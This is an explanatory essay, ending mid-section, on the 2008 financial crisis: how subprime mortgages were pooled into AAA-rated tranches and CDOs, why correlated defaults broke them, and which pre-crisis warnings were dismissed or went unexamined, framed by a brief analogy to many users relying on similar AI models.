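# The 2008 financial crisis: ignored warnings, hidden correlation, and the risk from many similar AI models

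## How mortgages became AAA securities, and how they failed

The 2008 financial crisis was a banking panic that began with losses on American home loans and spread to financial firms around the world. US house prices peaked in 2006 and then fell for about three years. Many borrowers defaulted, and bonds that banks, insurers and pension funds had bought as nearly riskless lost much of their value. In September 2008 the investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt, and banks largely stopped lending to each other. Congress voted down a $700 billion rescue, then passed it after heavy stock market losses.

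People still disagree about whether anyone could have foreseen the crisis. Some say those in charge dismissed clear warnings, while others say the models and data of the time could not show how mortgage securities would fail together. A similar question now arises about artificial intelligence, because many people and firms rely on a few similar AI models, which may make the same mistakes at once.

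### From a home loan to a bond

Until the early 1970s, American banks and savings institutions mostly made home loans from deposits and kept the loans until borrowers repaid them. Lenders later began selling the loans. The buyer, often an investment bank, pooled thousands of them and sold mortgage-backed securities (MBS), which are bonds paid from the borrowers' instalments. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies the federal government had created to support mortgage lending, guaranteed the MBS they issued against default. MBS issued by Wall Street usually carried no guarantee. Their share of new mortgage lending was about a tenth until 2003 and reached 38 percent in 2006, according to *Securitization and the Mortgage Crisis* (2010), a staff study for the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to explain the crisis.

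Many of the loans behind Wall Street's bonds were subprime mortgages, which went to borrowers with weak credit records or other clear risk factors. Lenders made about $600 billion of these loans in 2006. Ashcraft and Schuermann (2008), in *Understanding the Securitization of Subprime Mortgage Credit*, put the value of new subprime securities that year at about 75 percent of that amount.

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *The Mortgage Machine*, a chapter of its final report, traces one such security, CMLTI 2006-NC2. The loans came from New Century, a large subprime lender in California. Most had adjustable rates, typically a low rate for two or three years and a much higher one afterwards. Borrowers who could not afford the higher payments would have to refinance or sell, which was hard if the house had lost value. A fall in house prices therefore threatened all of these loans together.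 Statisticians call such a shared condition a common factor.

New Century took no deposits, so it borrowed the money it lent. Eight banks and securities firms, including Morgan Stanley, Barclays and Bear Stearns, supplied most of it for about two months and held the mortgages as collateral. Citigroup bought the mortgages in August 2006, and New Century repaid its lenders. Citigroup then issued about $946 million of bonds backed by the pool of mortgages. The bonds were divided into layers called tranches. Holders of junior tranches take losses first, and holders of senior tranches take them last.

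| Layer | Size | Rating | Some of the buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior | $737 million (78%) | AAA | Fannie Mae; the Federal Home Loan Bank of Chicago; banks in Germany, Italy and France; a fund in China |
| Mezzanine | $196 million (21%) | AA+ down to BB | Mostly other pools of securities; also asset managers, banks and a hedge fund |
| Equity | $13 million (1%) | None | Citigroup itself and Capmark Financial Group |

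Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P), the two largest rating agencies, rated the deal for a fee. AAA (Moody's writes Aaa) is the highest credit rating, meant for securities with almost no chance of default. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis* (2010), Moody's benchmark for this rating was an expected loss of less than $16 over five years on a $1 million bond. Regulators required American banks to hold five times as much capital against a BBB security as against an AAA one. Capital is the owners' money that absorbs losses.

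A simplified example from the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission shows how the layers work. Suppose the equity tranche makes up 1 percent of a deal, the BBB tranche 4 percent, and the AA and AAA tranches the remaining 95 percent. If the mortgages lose 4 percent of their value, the equity holders lose everything, the BBB holders lose three quarters of their money, and the AA and AAA holders receive full payment. Real deals had further cushions, such as the margin between the interest borrowers paid and the interest bondholders received.

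### Pooling the leftovers

The BBB tranches were hard to sell, so bankers created a buyer for them. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *The CDO Machine* quotes a Credit Suisse banker who told an industry conference, "So we created the investor." That buyer was a type of collateralized debt obligation (CDO), a security made by pooling bonds or loans and selling tranches of the pool. This type, called an ABS CDO, pools tranches of asset-backed securities, which by 2006 were mostly mortgage-backed.

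Part of an A-rated tranche of the Citigroup deal went into an ABS CDO called Kleros Real Estate Funding III. The Swiss bank UBS underwrote it, and Strategos Capital Management chose its contents, which included junior tranches of many other mortgage securities. Most of the bonds Kleros III issued were rated AAA. At least half of its lower-rated tranches went into other CDOs. A CDO made of other CDOs' tranches is called a CDO-squared, but an ABS CDO already has the same two-layer structure because the securities it holds are themselves tranches.

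Hedge funds often bought the equity of these CDOs, and other CDOs bought most of the middle tranches. Citigroup, Merrill Lynch and UBS kept many of the safest-looking tranches. Other holders insured theirs through credit default swaps, contracts in which the seller takes a regular fee and promises to cover losses if a security defaults. The insurance company AIG was the best-known seller. It had insured about $80 billion of securities by the time it stopped selling swaps on mortgage securities, according to Econlib, an online economics library.

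Coval, Jurek and Stafford (2009), in *The Economics of Structured Finance*, use two bonds to explain how a pool of BBB bonds could yield mostly AAA ones. Each bond pays $1 but has a 10 percent chance of defaulting and paying nothing. Someone pools them and sells two $1 claims on the pool. The junior claim fails if either bond defaults, and the senior claim fails only if both do. If the defaults are independent, the senior claim fails 1 percent of the time (10 percent of 10 percent). If the defaults always coincide, it fails 10 percent of the time, the same as either bond alone. Between these extremes, the senior claim's risk depends on the default correlation, which is how much more often the two bonds default together than they would if their defaults were independent.

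If the bonds default independently, the junior claim fails 19 percent of the time, which makes it a poor bond. But pooling it with a junior claim from another pair and splitting the pool in two again creates a new senior claim that fails only when both junior claims do, or 3.6 percent of the time. This new claim is much safer than any of the four original bonds, but only as long as their defaults are independent.

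That assumption mattered more with mortgages. A CDO might consist entirely of the BBB tranches in the simplified example above, each of which loses three quarters of its value when its mortgage pool loses 4 percent. In a typical CDO of this kind, about 24 percent of the bonds ranked below the AAA layer. If one mortgage pool in five loses 4 percent and the other BBB tranches lose nothing, the CDO loses 15 percent and its AAA holders lose nothing. If every pool loses 4 percent, the CDO loses 75 percent and its AAA holders lose about two thirds of their money.

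### Borrowed money and the road to Lehman

Leverage, or investing with borrowed money, magnified the damage. If a fund invests $5 of its own money and $95 of borrowed money, a 5 percent fall in its holdings wipes it out. Much of the borrowing was also short-term. Some firms used the repo market, where they pledged securities as collateral for loans as short as a day, and others sold commercial paper, which is short-dated debt. They had to keep renewing these loans while their mortgage bonds had years to run. If lenders doubted the collateral and refused to renew, a firm could run out of cash before its bonds had missed a payment. AIG faced a similar danger, because its contracts required it to hand over collateral if ratings fell.

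The market's doubts first appeared in the ABX, a family of indices that track the price of credit default swaps on subprime securities. Each index covers 20 deals at one rating level and starts at about 100. A fall means that insurance against default has become more expensive. In the chronology below, the index prices and downgrades come from the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, and the events of 2008 come from Econlib. The date of New Century's failure comes from Inside Mortgage Finance's *New Century Files for Bankruptcy as Most Mortgage REITs Falter in 2006* (2007).

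- April 2006: US house prices peak.
- January 2007: National prices are about 2 percent below the peak. Moody's reports sharply higher foreclosure rates on loans behind securities from late 2005 and early 2006.
- February 27, 2007: The newest ABX index for BBB tranches trades at 67.13.
- First week of April 2007: New Century files for bankruptcy.
- July 10–12, 2007: Moody's downgrades 399 tranches of 2006 subprime securities in an afternoon, including three from the Citigroup deal, and S&P downgrades 498 two days later. House prices have fallen about 4 percent.
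- August 2007: The AAA indices suffer their first significant falls, and the trouble reaches short-term funding. Two buyers of the Citigroup deal's mezzanine tranches, the investment vehicle Cheyne Finance and a fund run by the French bank BNP Paribas, are among those that set off the summer's panic.
- March 16, 2008: JPMorgan Chase takes over the investment bank Bear Stearns, with guarantees from the Federal Reserve.
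- September 7, 2008: The US Treasury takes control of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac.
- September 15, 2008: Lehman Brothers files for bankruptcy. A money market fund that holds its debt marks its shares below a dollar, and short-term lenders everywhere take fright.

House prices were 31 percent below their peak by the first quarter of 2009. Losses on AAA securities were very uneven. By June 2010, when the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's staff reported, just under 10 percent of the mortgage-backed tranches from 2006 that Moody's had rated Aaa had failed to make promised principal payments. The figure was 80 percent for Aaa tranches of ABS CDOs from the same year. Both rested largely on the same kinds of loans, but the CDOs depended far more heavily on junior tranches not failing together.

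### Two explanations

On the first account, the crisis was foreseeable and people with the power to prevent it chose not to. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission rejected the claim that no one could have foreseen it. Lenders had openly stopped checking many borrowers' incomes. The prospectus for a Goldman Sachs security made from New Century loans stated that a "substantial portion" of the loans would be exceptions to the lender's own guidelines. In October 2006 Mark Zandi, chief economist at a sister company of Moody's rating business, predicted the first fall in national house prices since the Great Depression. Lenders, bankers and rating agencies earned their fees on each deal regardless of how the loans later performed.

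The rival account is that the agencies had little relevant data to learn from. To rate an ABS CDO, an agency had to estimate how often mortgage securities would default together, and recent history contained no nationwide slump in house prices on this scale. Lenders and investors had expected good loans elsewhere to offset losses in one region. Jay Siegel, who helped develop Moody's mortgage model, told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that the national fall was "more stressful than the statistics call for". According to Econlib, the crisis surprised most economists, and prices fell further than some modellers had allowed for. If this account is right, a careful and honest analyst with the same data could have made the same mistake.

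The two accounts are often about different risks, so they conflict less than they seem to. Zandi was forecasting house prices, and someone could have fully accepted his forecast and still thought an AAA tranche was safe. In March 2007, when subprime loans were already going bad, Moody's wrote that loan performance would have to worsen significantly before most bonds rated A or higher were in danger. So it makes more sense to ask what people knew about each risk, and when, than whether "the crisis" was predictable.

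Some risks were the subject of a dismissed warning, meaning a specific warning that reached people who could have acted on it but didn't. Showing that a warning was dismissed requires a dated document or reliable testimony, a recipient with the power to respond, and a record of what that person then did. The warning also has to concern what went wrong, so general pessimism about debt does not count as a warning about AAA tranches.

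A risk was unexamined if the data and methods of the time could have shown it, but nobody looked or gave it weight. The best evidence is a calculation that shows the risk using only what was available beforehand. Moody's came close to providing one in March 2007, when it tested what would happen to a CDO made wholly of subprime securities if a tenth of them defaulted and the rest were downgraded by four notches. It found that every bond in the CDO would be downgraded. Evidence that nobody looked also matters. Jerome Fons, a former Moody's managing director, told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that he sat on a senior structured credit committee that never discussed the declining quality of the loans.

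A hidden risk is one that the data and methods of the time could not have shown. This is the hardest to establish, because showing that experts were surprised is not enough. A fair analysis of the data available then would also have to be reassuring, or too uncertain to guide anyone. The case is stronger if well-informed people kept the securities at their own expense, as Citigroup, Merrill Lynch and UBS did with the top tranches of their CDOs. But this is evidence only that they believed in the bonds, and they may never have checked whether that belief was justified. The answer also depends on the date, since a risk that nobody could have measured in 2004 might have been plain from the ABX index by the end of February 2007.

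## The warnings published before the crisis, and what inquiries made of them

The best-known warning of the crisis came from Raghuram Rajan in August 2005, three years before Lehman Brothers failed. Rajan was then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which monitors the world economy for its member governments. He was speaking in Jackson Hole, Wyoming, at the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City's annual meeting of central bankers. That year's meeting was a tribute to Alan Greenspan, who would soon retire after 18 years as chairman of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank.

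### Rajan at Jackson Hole

Rajan (2005), in *The Greenspan Era*, argued that the way fund managers were paid and judged encouraged them to take hidden risks and to copy one another. Bank managers in the 1950s and 1960s had earned mostly fixed salaries. The fund managers who had since taken over much of the investing earned far more in good years and lost little in bad ones, and their clients compared them with rivals. A manager could take a hidden risk by guaranteeing someone else's debt, for example, and collect fees that looked like pure profit until the debtor defaulted. Economists call a small chance of a very large loss a tail risk. A manager who bought what everyone else was buying could never do much worse than they did. In a boom, such copying pushed prices too high, which made a sudden large loss more likely. Low interest rates gave managers more reason both to take hidden risks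 and to copy one another.

Rajan warned that banks might not be able to help when the loss came. They could sell ordinary loans, but they kept the complicated risks left over and needed active markets to hedge them. In a crisis, other lenders might doubt the banks' soundness and withhold cash when everyone needed it. He concluded that pay and competition could produce "more correlation in behavior than is desirable" and a greater, though still small, chance of a catastrophic meltdown.

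In the full paper, *Has Financial Development Made the World Riskier?*, Rajan (2005) came a little closer to mortgages, writing that banks had an incentive to supply whatever home loans were in demand, even risky interest-only ones. He also warned that holdings a firm expected to offset each other could all fall together, as many investments did after Russia defaulted in 1998. In a footnote, he added that corporate bond ratings could mislead buyers in the CDO market.

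He did not say when a crisis might come or what might trigger it. He thought financial innovation had on balance made the world much better off, and said that only a real test of the system would show whether his worries were serious. He was wrong about which risks banks would keep. He expected them to hold the first-loss piece of the loans they sold, but Merrill Lynch, for one, lost billions on tranches its managers had thought safer than AAA.

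Donald Kohn, a governor of the Federal Reserve, and Hyun Song Shin of the London School of Economics gave prepared replies (Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, 2005). In *Comments on Raghuram G. Rajan's Paper*, Kohn (2005) defended what he called the Greenspan doctrine, which held that new financial instruments let institutions spread their risks and choose which ones to bear, so the whole system absorbs shocks better. Kohn said that individual investors might be taking more risk, but that this did not mean more systemic risk, the risk that many parts of a system fail together and the system stops working.

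Kohn pointed out that growth and inflation had been unusually steady for twenty years, and that banks had kept lending between 2001 and 2003 even though share prices plunged and many companies defaulted. More herding by investors should have made markets more volatile, but volatility showed no upward trend. Japan, the industrial country that had suffered most from financial trouble, still relied on old-fashioned banks. As for pay, Kohn expected most fund managers' employers to restrain them, because these institutions valued their own reputations.

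Rajan had already answered some of this in his speech. A long period of calm is weak evidence about rare losses, and a fall in share prices may do less harm than a shock to credit. The downturn of 2001–03 had not shown what would happen if many banks and funds lost money on assets that they had financed with overnight loans. Kohn accepted that people might think the economy more stable than it was, and he saw a need for better disclosure and safer settlement systems. But he rejected the proposal to regulate pay and the idea that the new system was more fragile than the old.

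Others were less polite. Lawrence Summers, a former Treasury secretary, called the paper's premise misguided. Rajan later wrote that he had felt like "an early Christian who had wandered into a convention of half-starved lions".

### Credit, house prices and bad loans

Researchers at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, had already given a broader warning. Claudio Borio and Philip Lowe argued in 2002, and Borio and William White in 2003, that fast credit growth together with rising asset prices was dangerous even when inflation was low. Lenders accept houses or shares as security, so higher prices support more lending, which raises prices again. When prices fall, borrowers owe more than their assets are worth. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *Early Analysis and Diagnosis of Factors Leading to the Crisis*, a list of warnings made before 2007, credits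 them with urging central banks to consider this danger when setting interest rates.

Federal Reserve officials knew this work and disagreed with it. They thought a central bank could not reliably identify a bubble and should instead cut interest rates after one burst. The BIS researchers gave no date for a crisis and did not single out American mortgages. Their warning depends on how well credit growth predicts crises, which is a statistical question.

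Robert Shiller, an economist at Yale, was more specific about housing. In the 2005 edition of his book *Irrational Exuberance*, he compared the boom with more than a century of US house prices and found nothing to match it. He attributed the boom to speculation, with people buying because prices had risen and thereby raising them further. He thought a fall in prices could bankrupt many households and then some of their lenders. He did not say when prices would fall or analyse mortgage securities. In the summer of 2005, Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, gave the usual reply that house prices had never fallen nationwide and would more likely level off.

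In 2006 Nouriel Roubini, an economist at New York University, told an audience at the IMF that a housing bust could cause a deep recession with effects around the world, according to INTHEBLACK's *6 economists who predicted the global financial crisis*. He also asked which institutions held the mortgage risk and what would happen to them after a bust. Anirvan Banerji, the economist who responded to the talk, objected that Roubini had not used a mathematical model.

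Roubini was right about the recession, but his earlier warning about the dollar was wrong. In 2005 he and a co-author warned that foreign lenders might soon stop financing American deficits, which would send the dollar down and interest rates up. The dollar rose during the panic of 2008, as investors rushed to buy US government debt. He made his most precise forecast, that one or two large securities firms might fail, in early 2008, about six months after the panic in short-term funding began.

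Around 2000, Edward Gramlich, a Federal Reserve governor, privately urged Greenspan to send inspectors into the consumer-lending companies owned by large banking groups. Gramlich was worried about abusive loans to poor borrowers, and expected foreclosures rather than a banking panic. He also thought subprime lending had helped many people buy homes. Greenspan opposed the idea, arguing that inspecting so many lenders would be a huge task and that borrowers might take a light inspection as a seal of approval. Gramlich did not take the proposal to the full board.

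The other warning came in September 2004 from Chris Swecker, who ran criminal investigations at the FBI. He told reporters that mortgage fraud could become an epidemic, and compared the possible damage to the savings and loan crisis, in which hundreds of American lenders had failed in the 1980s and early 1990s. If brokers inflated borrowers' incomes and appraisers inflated house values, lenders would lose money on the loans. Swecker was concerned with losses from crime, and much of the worst lending was legal. But he described a real defect in the loans two years before Citigroup bought the New Century pool.

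### Derivatives, ratings and where the risk had gone

In early 2003 the investor Warren Buffett told shareholders of his company, Berkshire Hathaway, that derivatives were "financial weapons of mass destruction". Derivatives are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as a bond or an interest rate, and credit default swaps are one type. Buffett pointed out that many derivatives require a firm to hand over collateral if its credit rating falls. A firm already in difficulty would then need a lot of cash quickly, which could lead to further downgrades and further demands for collateral. He also worried that a few dealers held much of the risk, so trouble at one could quickly spread to the others.

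Buffett's 2003 warning about derivatives was one of the most accurate forecasts of how the panic would spread, and it came close to describing what happened to AIG five years later. Greenspan argued the opposite in a speech that spring, saying the benefits of derivatives had outweighed their costs. But Buffett missed the cause of the panic. He said little about home loans, and Berkshire was then a large shareholder in Moody's. He later told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that he, too, had failed to see how far house prices could fall.

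Some earlier warnings had proposed remedies. In 1998 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates futures markets, suggested stronger disclosure and oversight for privately traded derivatives. The Treasury and the Federal Reserve objected, and Congress suspended the effort, then exempted most of these contracts from regulation in 2000. That same year the Shadow Financial Regulatory Committee, an independent group of financial experts, criticised plans to let banks hold less capital against highly rated assets, citing the rating agencies' conflicts of interest. American regulators adopted such a rule for asset-backed securities the following year.

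The IMF Independent Evaluation Office found further warnings inside the IMF. In 2006, a member of the executive board said that credit risk that seemed to have left the banks might not have left. The same year, a team of the IMF's financial experts wrote in a background paper for talks between governments that the newer kinds of mortgage had only a short default history, and that lower house prices and a weak economy could make many more borrowers fall behind. Banks in several countries had invested in American mortgage securities. The team wrote that because nobody knew where the risk had ended up, it might be concentrated in ways that would spread a crisis.

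This warning came closer than any other in this group to describing the events of 2007. But the team also wrote that it was hard to assess how untested products would behave under global stress, and that they had left these effects out of their analysis of banks.

### Counting the warnings

In *Warnings Unheeded*, the economist Kim Kaivanto systematically counted the warnings that were direct, explicit, credible and documented, and found at least 24 between 2000 and April 2007. Including private communications, such as those of hedge funds betting against mortgages, would raise the number.

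After Queen Elizabeth II asked economists in November 2008 why nobody had noticed the crisis coming, the British Academy held a forum and sent her a letter. Besley and Hennessy (2009), in *The Global Financial Crisis*, mainly blamed a failure of collective imagination, saying that experts had judged individual risks to be small and overlooked the risk to the whole system. Kaivanto accepts that this popular explanation may explain why people missed some of the signs, but argues that officials needed no imagination to understand a warning that someone had already spelled out.

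Kaivanto's count disproves the claim that nobody saw trouble coming, but it doesn't show that officials should have believed the people who did. Kaivanto chose the warnings after the crisis, when it was clear which ones had come true. Twenty-four warnings in a little over seven years is about three a year. If credible people issue that many such warnings during every boom, including the booms that end quietly, the warnings are almost no help in telling whether a crisis is near. To judge their value, one would also have to count the equally direct and credible warnings of disasters that never came.

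False alarms were common, sometimes in the same document as a correct warning. In 2004 IMF economists were "particularly concerned" about property prices in Britain, Australia, Ireland and Spain, and less so about the United States and New Zealand. Ireland and Spain later had severe property crashes, but Australia had neither a deep fall in house prices nor a banking collapse. The crisis began in the United States, one of the two countries that had worried the economists less.

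Officials also have reasons to issue warnings they do not expect to come true. Howard Davies, who took over banking supervision at the Bank of England in 1995, wrote in Project Syndicate's *The New Risks in Risk Regulation* that regulators believe an occasional dark warning does them little harm and lets them say "We told you so" if something goes wrong. People who know this will discount what regulators say.

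A list of warnings also leaves out the reassurances. Anyone forming a view in 2005 would have heard both Rajan and Kohn, who were each credible, explicit and on the record, and Kaivanto's criteria would not have helped them choose between the two. The criteria also do not require that a warning reached someone with the power to act, and without knowing that, we cannot tell whether anyone dismissed it.

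### The Inquiry Commission and its dissenters

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission had the power to question those people. It interviewed more than 700 witnesses and held 19 days of public hearings, according to HousingWire's *Commission finds financial crisis was avoidable*. Six of its ten members endorsed the final report in January 2011, and the four chosen by Republicans dissented.

The majority concluded that the crisis was avoidable and that those in charge had "ignored or discounted" the warning signs. They blamed human action and inaction, "not … Mother Nature or computer models gone haywire". Their main example was the Federal Reserve, which alone had the power to set lending standards for all mortgages and did not use it. They also rejected the excuse that regulators lacked authority. The Securities and Exchange Commission, for instance, could have made the big investment banks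 hold more capital, and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York could have restrained Citigroup.

These findings are stronger evidence of what officials had the power to do than of what they could have known, because most of the signs the majority listed were facts about the boom: risky lending, rising house prices, growing household debt, and more trading in derivatives and overnight loans. Each was visible, but observers still had to work out what they meant together. The majority themselves found that senior officials had debated whether there was a housing bubble without recognising that its collapse could threaten the entire financial system. Officials had believed that risk was spread widely, but it was concentrated.

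The events of 2007 and 2008 support that finding. When two Bear Stearns hedge funds collapsed in June 2007, Federal Reserve officials thought the funds' position was fairly unusual, although many other funds held similar securities. That summer Bernanke, by then chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson said publicly that the trouble in subprime mortgages would stay contained. A month before Lehman failed, the New York Fed was still trying to find out how Lehman's derivatives contracts would affect other firms. These officials had the strongest reasons to understand the system and the best access to it. By mid-2007, however, they could see the ABX index and the first mass downgrades, so they had little excuse for ignorance by then.

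The majority's remark about computers simplifies their view of models. They also found that banks and rating agencies had treated mathematical models as reliable predictors, too often in place of judgement. So they thought the models had failed, but they held people responsible for trusting them.

Lloyd Blankfein, the chief executive of Goldman Sachs, testified to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission in January 2010 and compared the crisis to an unlikely run of hurricanes. Phil Angelides, who chaired the Commission, replied that the crisis was the work of men and women, not an act of God. The comparison is also weak because insuring against hurricanes does not make them more likely, whereas bankers created CDOs partly to find buyers for junior tranches, and so financed more of the lending that later failed.

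In his September 2010 testimony, Bernanke distinguished the triggers of the crisis from the vulnerabilities that made it so damaging. Losses on subprime mortgages were a trigger, he said, but were too small to explain what followed. The vulnerabilities included heavy borrowing and a dependence on short-term loans. Bernanke had his own record to defend, but his distinction helps explain why someone who had believed every warning about subprime lending could still have expected a far milder crisis.

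Three of the dissenters, Hennessey, Holtz-Eakin and Thomas, put a similar idea at the centre of their account. *Causes of the Financial and Economic Crisis* named ten causes, from a worldwide credit bubble to the final panic. Thomas told a House committee that all ten were necessary and together sufficient. He described the crisis as a financial panic set off by concentrated, correlated housing risk.

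In *What Caused the Financial Crisis?*, Thomas, Hennessey and Holtz-Eakin (2011) distinguished two ways many firms can fail. In contagion, one firm's collapse causes losses at the firms that dealt with it. In a common shock, unconnected firms fail at about the same time because they made the same bad bet, in this case on housing. A regulator who maps every contract between banks may see how contagion could spread, but will miss the common shock unless someone also compares what the banks own.

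Thomas and colleagues also thought it dangerous to conclude that more regulation, fewer housing subsidies and more responsible bankers would have prevented the crisis, because such explanations leave out how many countries it hit. This is a fair objection to the majority calling the crisis "avoidable", since an American regulator could not have stopped Ireland's boom. It is less persuasive about the Citigroup deal and thousands like it, which depended on loans that the Federal Reserve could have restricted.

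The fourth dissenter, Peter Wallison, argued that government housing policy had caused the crisis, mainly by pushing Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to support loans to weaker borrowers. In *The Crisis Commission's Failure* (RealClearMarkets, 2011), he complained that the majority had written a narrative rather than a coherent account of causes. The think tank R Street (2016) contrasts the majority, who blamed too little government intervention, with Wallison, who blamed too much.

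In his dissent, Wallison also argued that investors underestimated how many weak loans existed because they assumed Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac were still buying mostly sound ones. If he was right, part of the risk was hidden from outsiders, though not from the two companies. But that cannot explain why buyers trusted Wall Street's own subprime securities, whose prospectuses openly described weak lending.

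### Inside the IMF and the Federal Reserve

In 2011 the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office examined why the IMF had given no clear warning even though some of its own staff were worried. It mainly blamed groupthink, the tendency of a close-knit group to leave its shared assumptions unchallenged. Most IMF economists believed that markets would discipline banks and that a major crisis was unlikely in a rich country. They worried more about a disorderly fall in the dollar than about any other risk. They were also reluctant to contradict the Federal Reserve and other central banks, which had better data and many respected economists.

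The evaluators also reported that warnings did not spread within the IMF and that departments kept information to themselves. Almost half of the surveyed economists in departments that dealt with individual countries seldom or never used its *Global Financial Stability Report*, where several of the warnings had appeared. Some senior staff thought that strong dissent could "ruin one's career". Others softened their criticism because they expected their managers to side with powerful governments. However, staff reported no open pressure to change their conclusions about the United States.

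The evaluators accepted that information was incomplete but denied that this was a core reason for the failure, which is their most important finding for the dispute about hidden risk. IMF economists had ignored or misread available figures on credit growth, borrowing and household finances. They had also praised securitisation for spreading risk, though they lacked the data to check that it did. In April 2008 they estimated the financial sector's losses without access to any more data than before.

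The estimate in the last example came after downgrades and the fall in the ABX had made the losses plain to everyone, so it does not show what the economists could have worked out in 2006. The praise for securitisation is better evidence, because a lack of data should have made them less confident about good news as well as bad.

The sociologists Neil Fligstein, Jonah Stuart Brundage and Michael Schultz looked for a similar pattern in transcripts of the meetings at which Federal Reserve officials set interest rates (*Seeing Like the Fed*, 2017). They found that the officials understood the economy mainly through macroeconomics, the study of totals such as output, employment and inflation, which gave little attention to how banks packaged and financed mortgages. Officials discussed troubling facts but tended to treat them as minor or normal, and were slow to connect foreclosures with mortgage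 securities and the wider economy.

This helps to explain how intelligent people could discuss housing for years and still be surprised. If officials had the relevant facts but did not connect them, they left at least part of the risk unexamined. But transcripts record only what people discussed, so they cannot show whether trying to connect the facts would have led to a reassuring answer or an alarming one.

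### The case that the signals were weak

The political scientists Andrew Hindmoor and Allan McConnell think that most of these inquiries suffered from hindsight. In *Why Didn't They See it Coming?* (2013), they contrast "backward mapping", which starts from the disaster and looks for missed clues, with "forward mapping", which starts from what people believed at the time. Using forward mapping, they find that the signals in Britain and the United States were ambiguous and fragmented.

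McConnell (2014), in *Failures to Anticipate the Global Financial Crisis*, lists the conditions that would have to hold before one could say that leaders should have seen the crisis coming:

- The warnings were clear and came from credible sources.
- They concerned something important enough to justify acting early.
- Institutions passed them on effectively.
- The benefits of acting outweighed the costs.
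- Decision-makers had a pathological attitude to evidence of likely failure.

He argues that none of these held to any significant degree. From 2004 until about mid-2007, banks were profitable, their capital looked stable and inflation was steady. The few signals of danger often came from risk managers, whom colleagues regarded as professional pessimists. Governments were more worried about terrorism and the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. No institution was responsible for combining scattered warnings, and a regulator who tried to restrain banks during a boom would have met fierce resistance.

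The evidence is most detailed for Britain. Hindmoor and McConnell (2014), in *Who saw it coming?*, read speeches by the finance minister and Bank of England officials, regulators' reports, newspaper editorials, bank accounts, credit rating reports, parliamentary questions and academic work, and tracked bank share prices. They found that few people recognised serious weaknesses before September 2007, when depositors queued to withdraw their savings from Northern Rock, a British mortgage bank. Their survey includes reassurances and silence as well as warnings, so it avoids the main fault of listing only the warnings that proved correct. It also covers people with money at stake, such as shareholders, who had good reason to look for trouble.

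But the loans were made in the United States, where foreclosure reports and the fall in the ABX had given specialists clearer signals than those in Britain by the end of February 2007. The claim that the signals were mostly positive is plausible for 2004 and 2005 but hard to defend for mortgage securities in the spring of 2007.

The fifth condition is also too strict, because a decision-maker can dismiss a good warning out of habit, overwork or deference, without any pathology. McConnell himself explains that faith in self-correcting markets filtered warnings out or made the risks seem acceptable, which implies that there were warnings. His argument weakens the charge that leaders were corrupt or stupid, but it does not show that the risk was invisible.

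One of McConnell's readers made a related objection, pointing out that some bankers were betting against assets they recommended to clients, so not everyone shared the prevailing faith. McConnell replied that critics warn of some crisis every day, and that such warnings almost lose their value. His reply works well against general predictions of a debt crisis, such as the economist Ann Pettifor's in 2003, which Obserwator Finansowy's *Two Timelines for the Global Financial Collapse* quotes. It is a weaker answer to the Shadow Financial Regulatory Committee, which objected to a particular rule and explained why.

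### Which warnings officials dismissed

The warnings varied a good deal in how specific they were, whom they reached and how those people responded, so not all of them count as dismissed.

| Warning | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Commodity Futures Trading Commission on derivatives, 1998 | Dismissed | It proposed specific oversight, and Congress blocked it |
| Gramlich on subprime lenders, about 2000 | Dismissed | Greenspan could have supported inspections and declined |
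| Shadow Financial Regulatory Committee on ratings, 2000 | Dismissed | Regulators tied banks' capital to ratings the next year |
| BIS researchers on credit booms, 2002–03 | Dismissed as advice on interest rates | Central bankers considered the advice and rejected it, but it did not single out American mortgages |
| Buffett on derivatives, 2003 | Partly dismissed | Greenspan disagreed in public, but Buffett had proposed no particular remedy |
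| FBI on mortgage fraud, 2004 | Probably dismissed | Lenders went on accepting incomes that they had not checked |
| Rajan on pay, herding and liquidity, 2005 | Dismissed | Kohn heard the argument and opposed the main remedy |
| Shiller on house prices, 2005 | Not established | Officials knew the argument, but he gave no date and asked no one in particular to act |
| Roubini on housing and banks, 2006 | Not established | The IMF had no power over American lenders, who had already made many of the worst loans |
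| IMF experts on mortgage securities, 2006 | Unexamined | They described the danger and left it out of their analysis |

The dismissed warnings about poor lending, reliance on ratings, unregulated derivatives and fragile funding covered much of what went wrong. On these issues, the Commission's majority makes the stronger argument, although some people who rejected the warnings gave serious reasons.

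None of the warnings in the table predicted that AAA tranches of ABS CDOs would fail together. The closest were from Rajan, on the mechanism, and the IMF's experts, on the assets. Rajan described investments that move independently in normal times and fall together in a crisis, but his example was the 1998 turmoil and he did not apply the idea to mortgage securities. The IMF's experts named mortgage securities and feared that the risk was concentrated, but they did not explain how a fall in national house prices could wipe out the junior tranches of many pools at once.

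A regulator could therefore have acted on all of these warnings and still believed that an AAA rating on an ABS CDO was sound. Tighter lending rules would still have made the securities safer by keeping some bad loans out of them. The public warnings do not show whether the risk of joint failure was hidden or merely unexamined, because mortgage analysts shared many of their scenarios only with clients and colleagues, and specialists discussed the correlation models mostly among themselves.

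## Whether credit booms predicted the crisis statistically

The BIS researchers' warning was a general claim about how banking crises begin, so anyone with enough historical data could test it, including on booms that ended without a crisis. Testing it means measuring how often a banking crisis followed fast rises in lending and asset prices, and checking whether someone could have known this in 2005 or 2006.

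### How an early-warning indicator works

An early-warning indicator is a rule that raises an alarm when an economic measure, such as the growth of household debt, exceeds a threshold. The alarm counts as correct if a crisis begins within a set time, called the horizon. Researchers choose the measure, threshold and horizon, and usually treat one country in one year, called a country-year, as the unit.

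An alarm is a hit if a crisis begins within the horizon and a false alarm if none does. A crisis that begins without an alarm is a miss. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses, and no threshold removes both.

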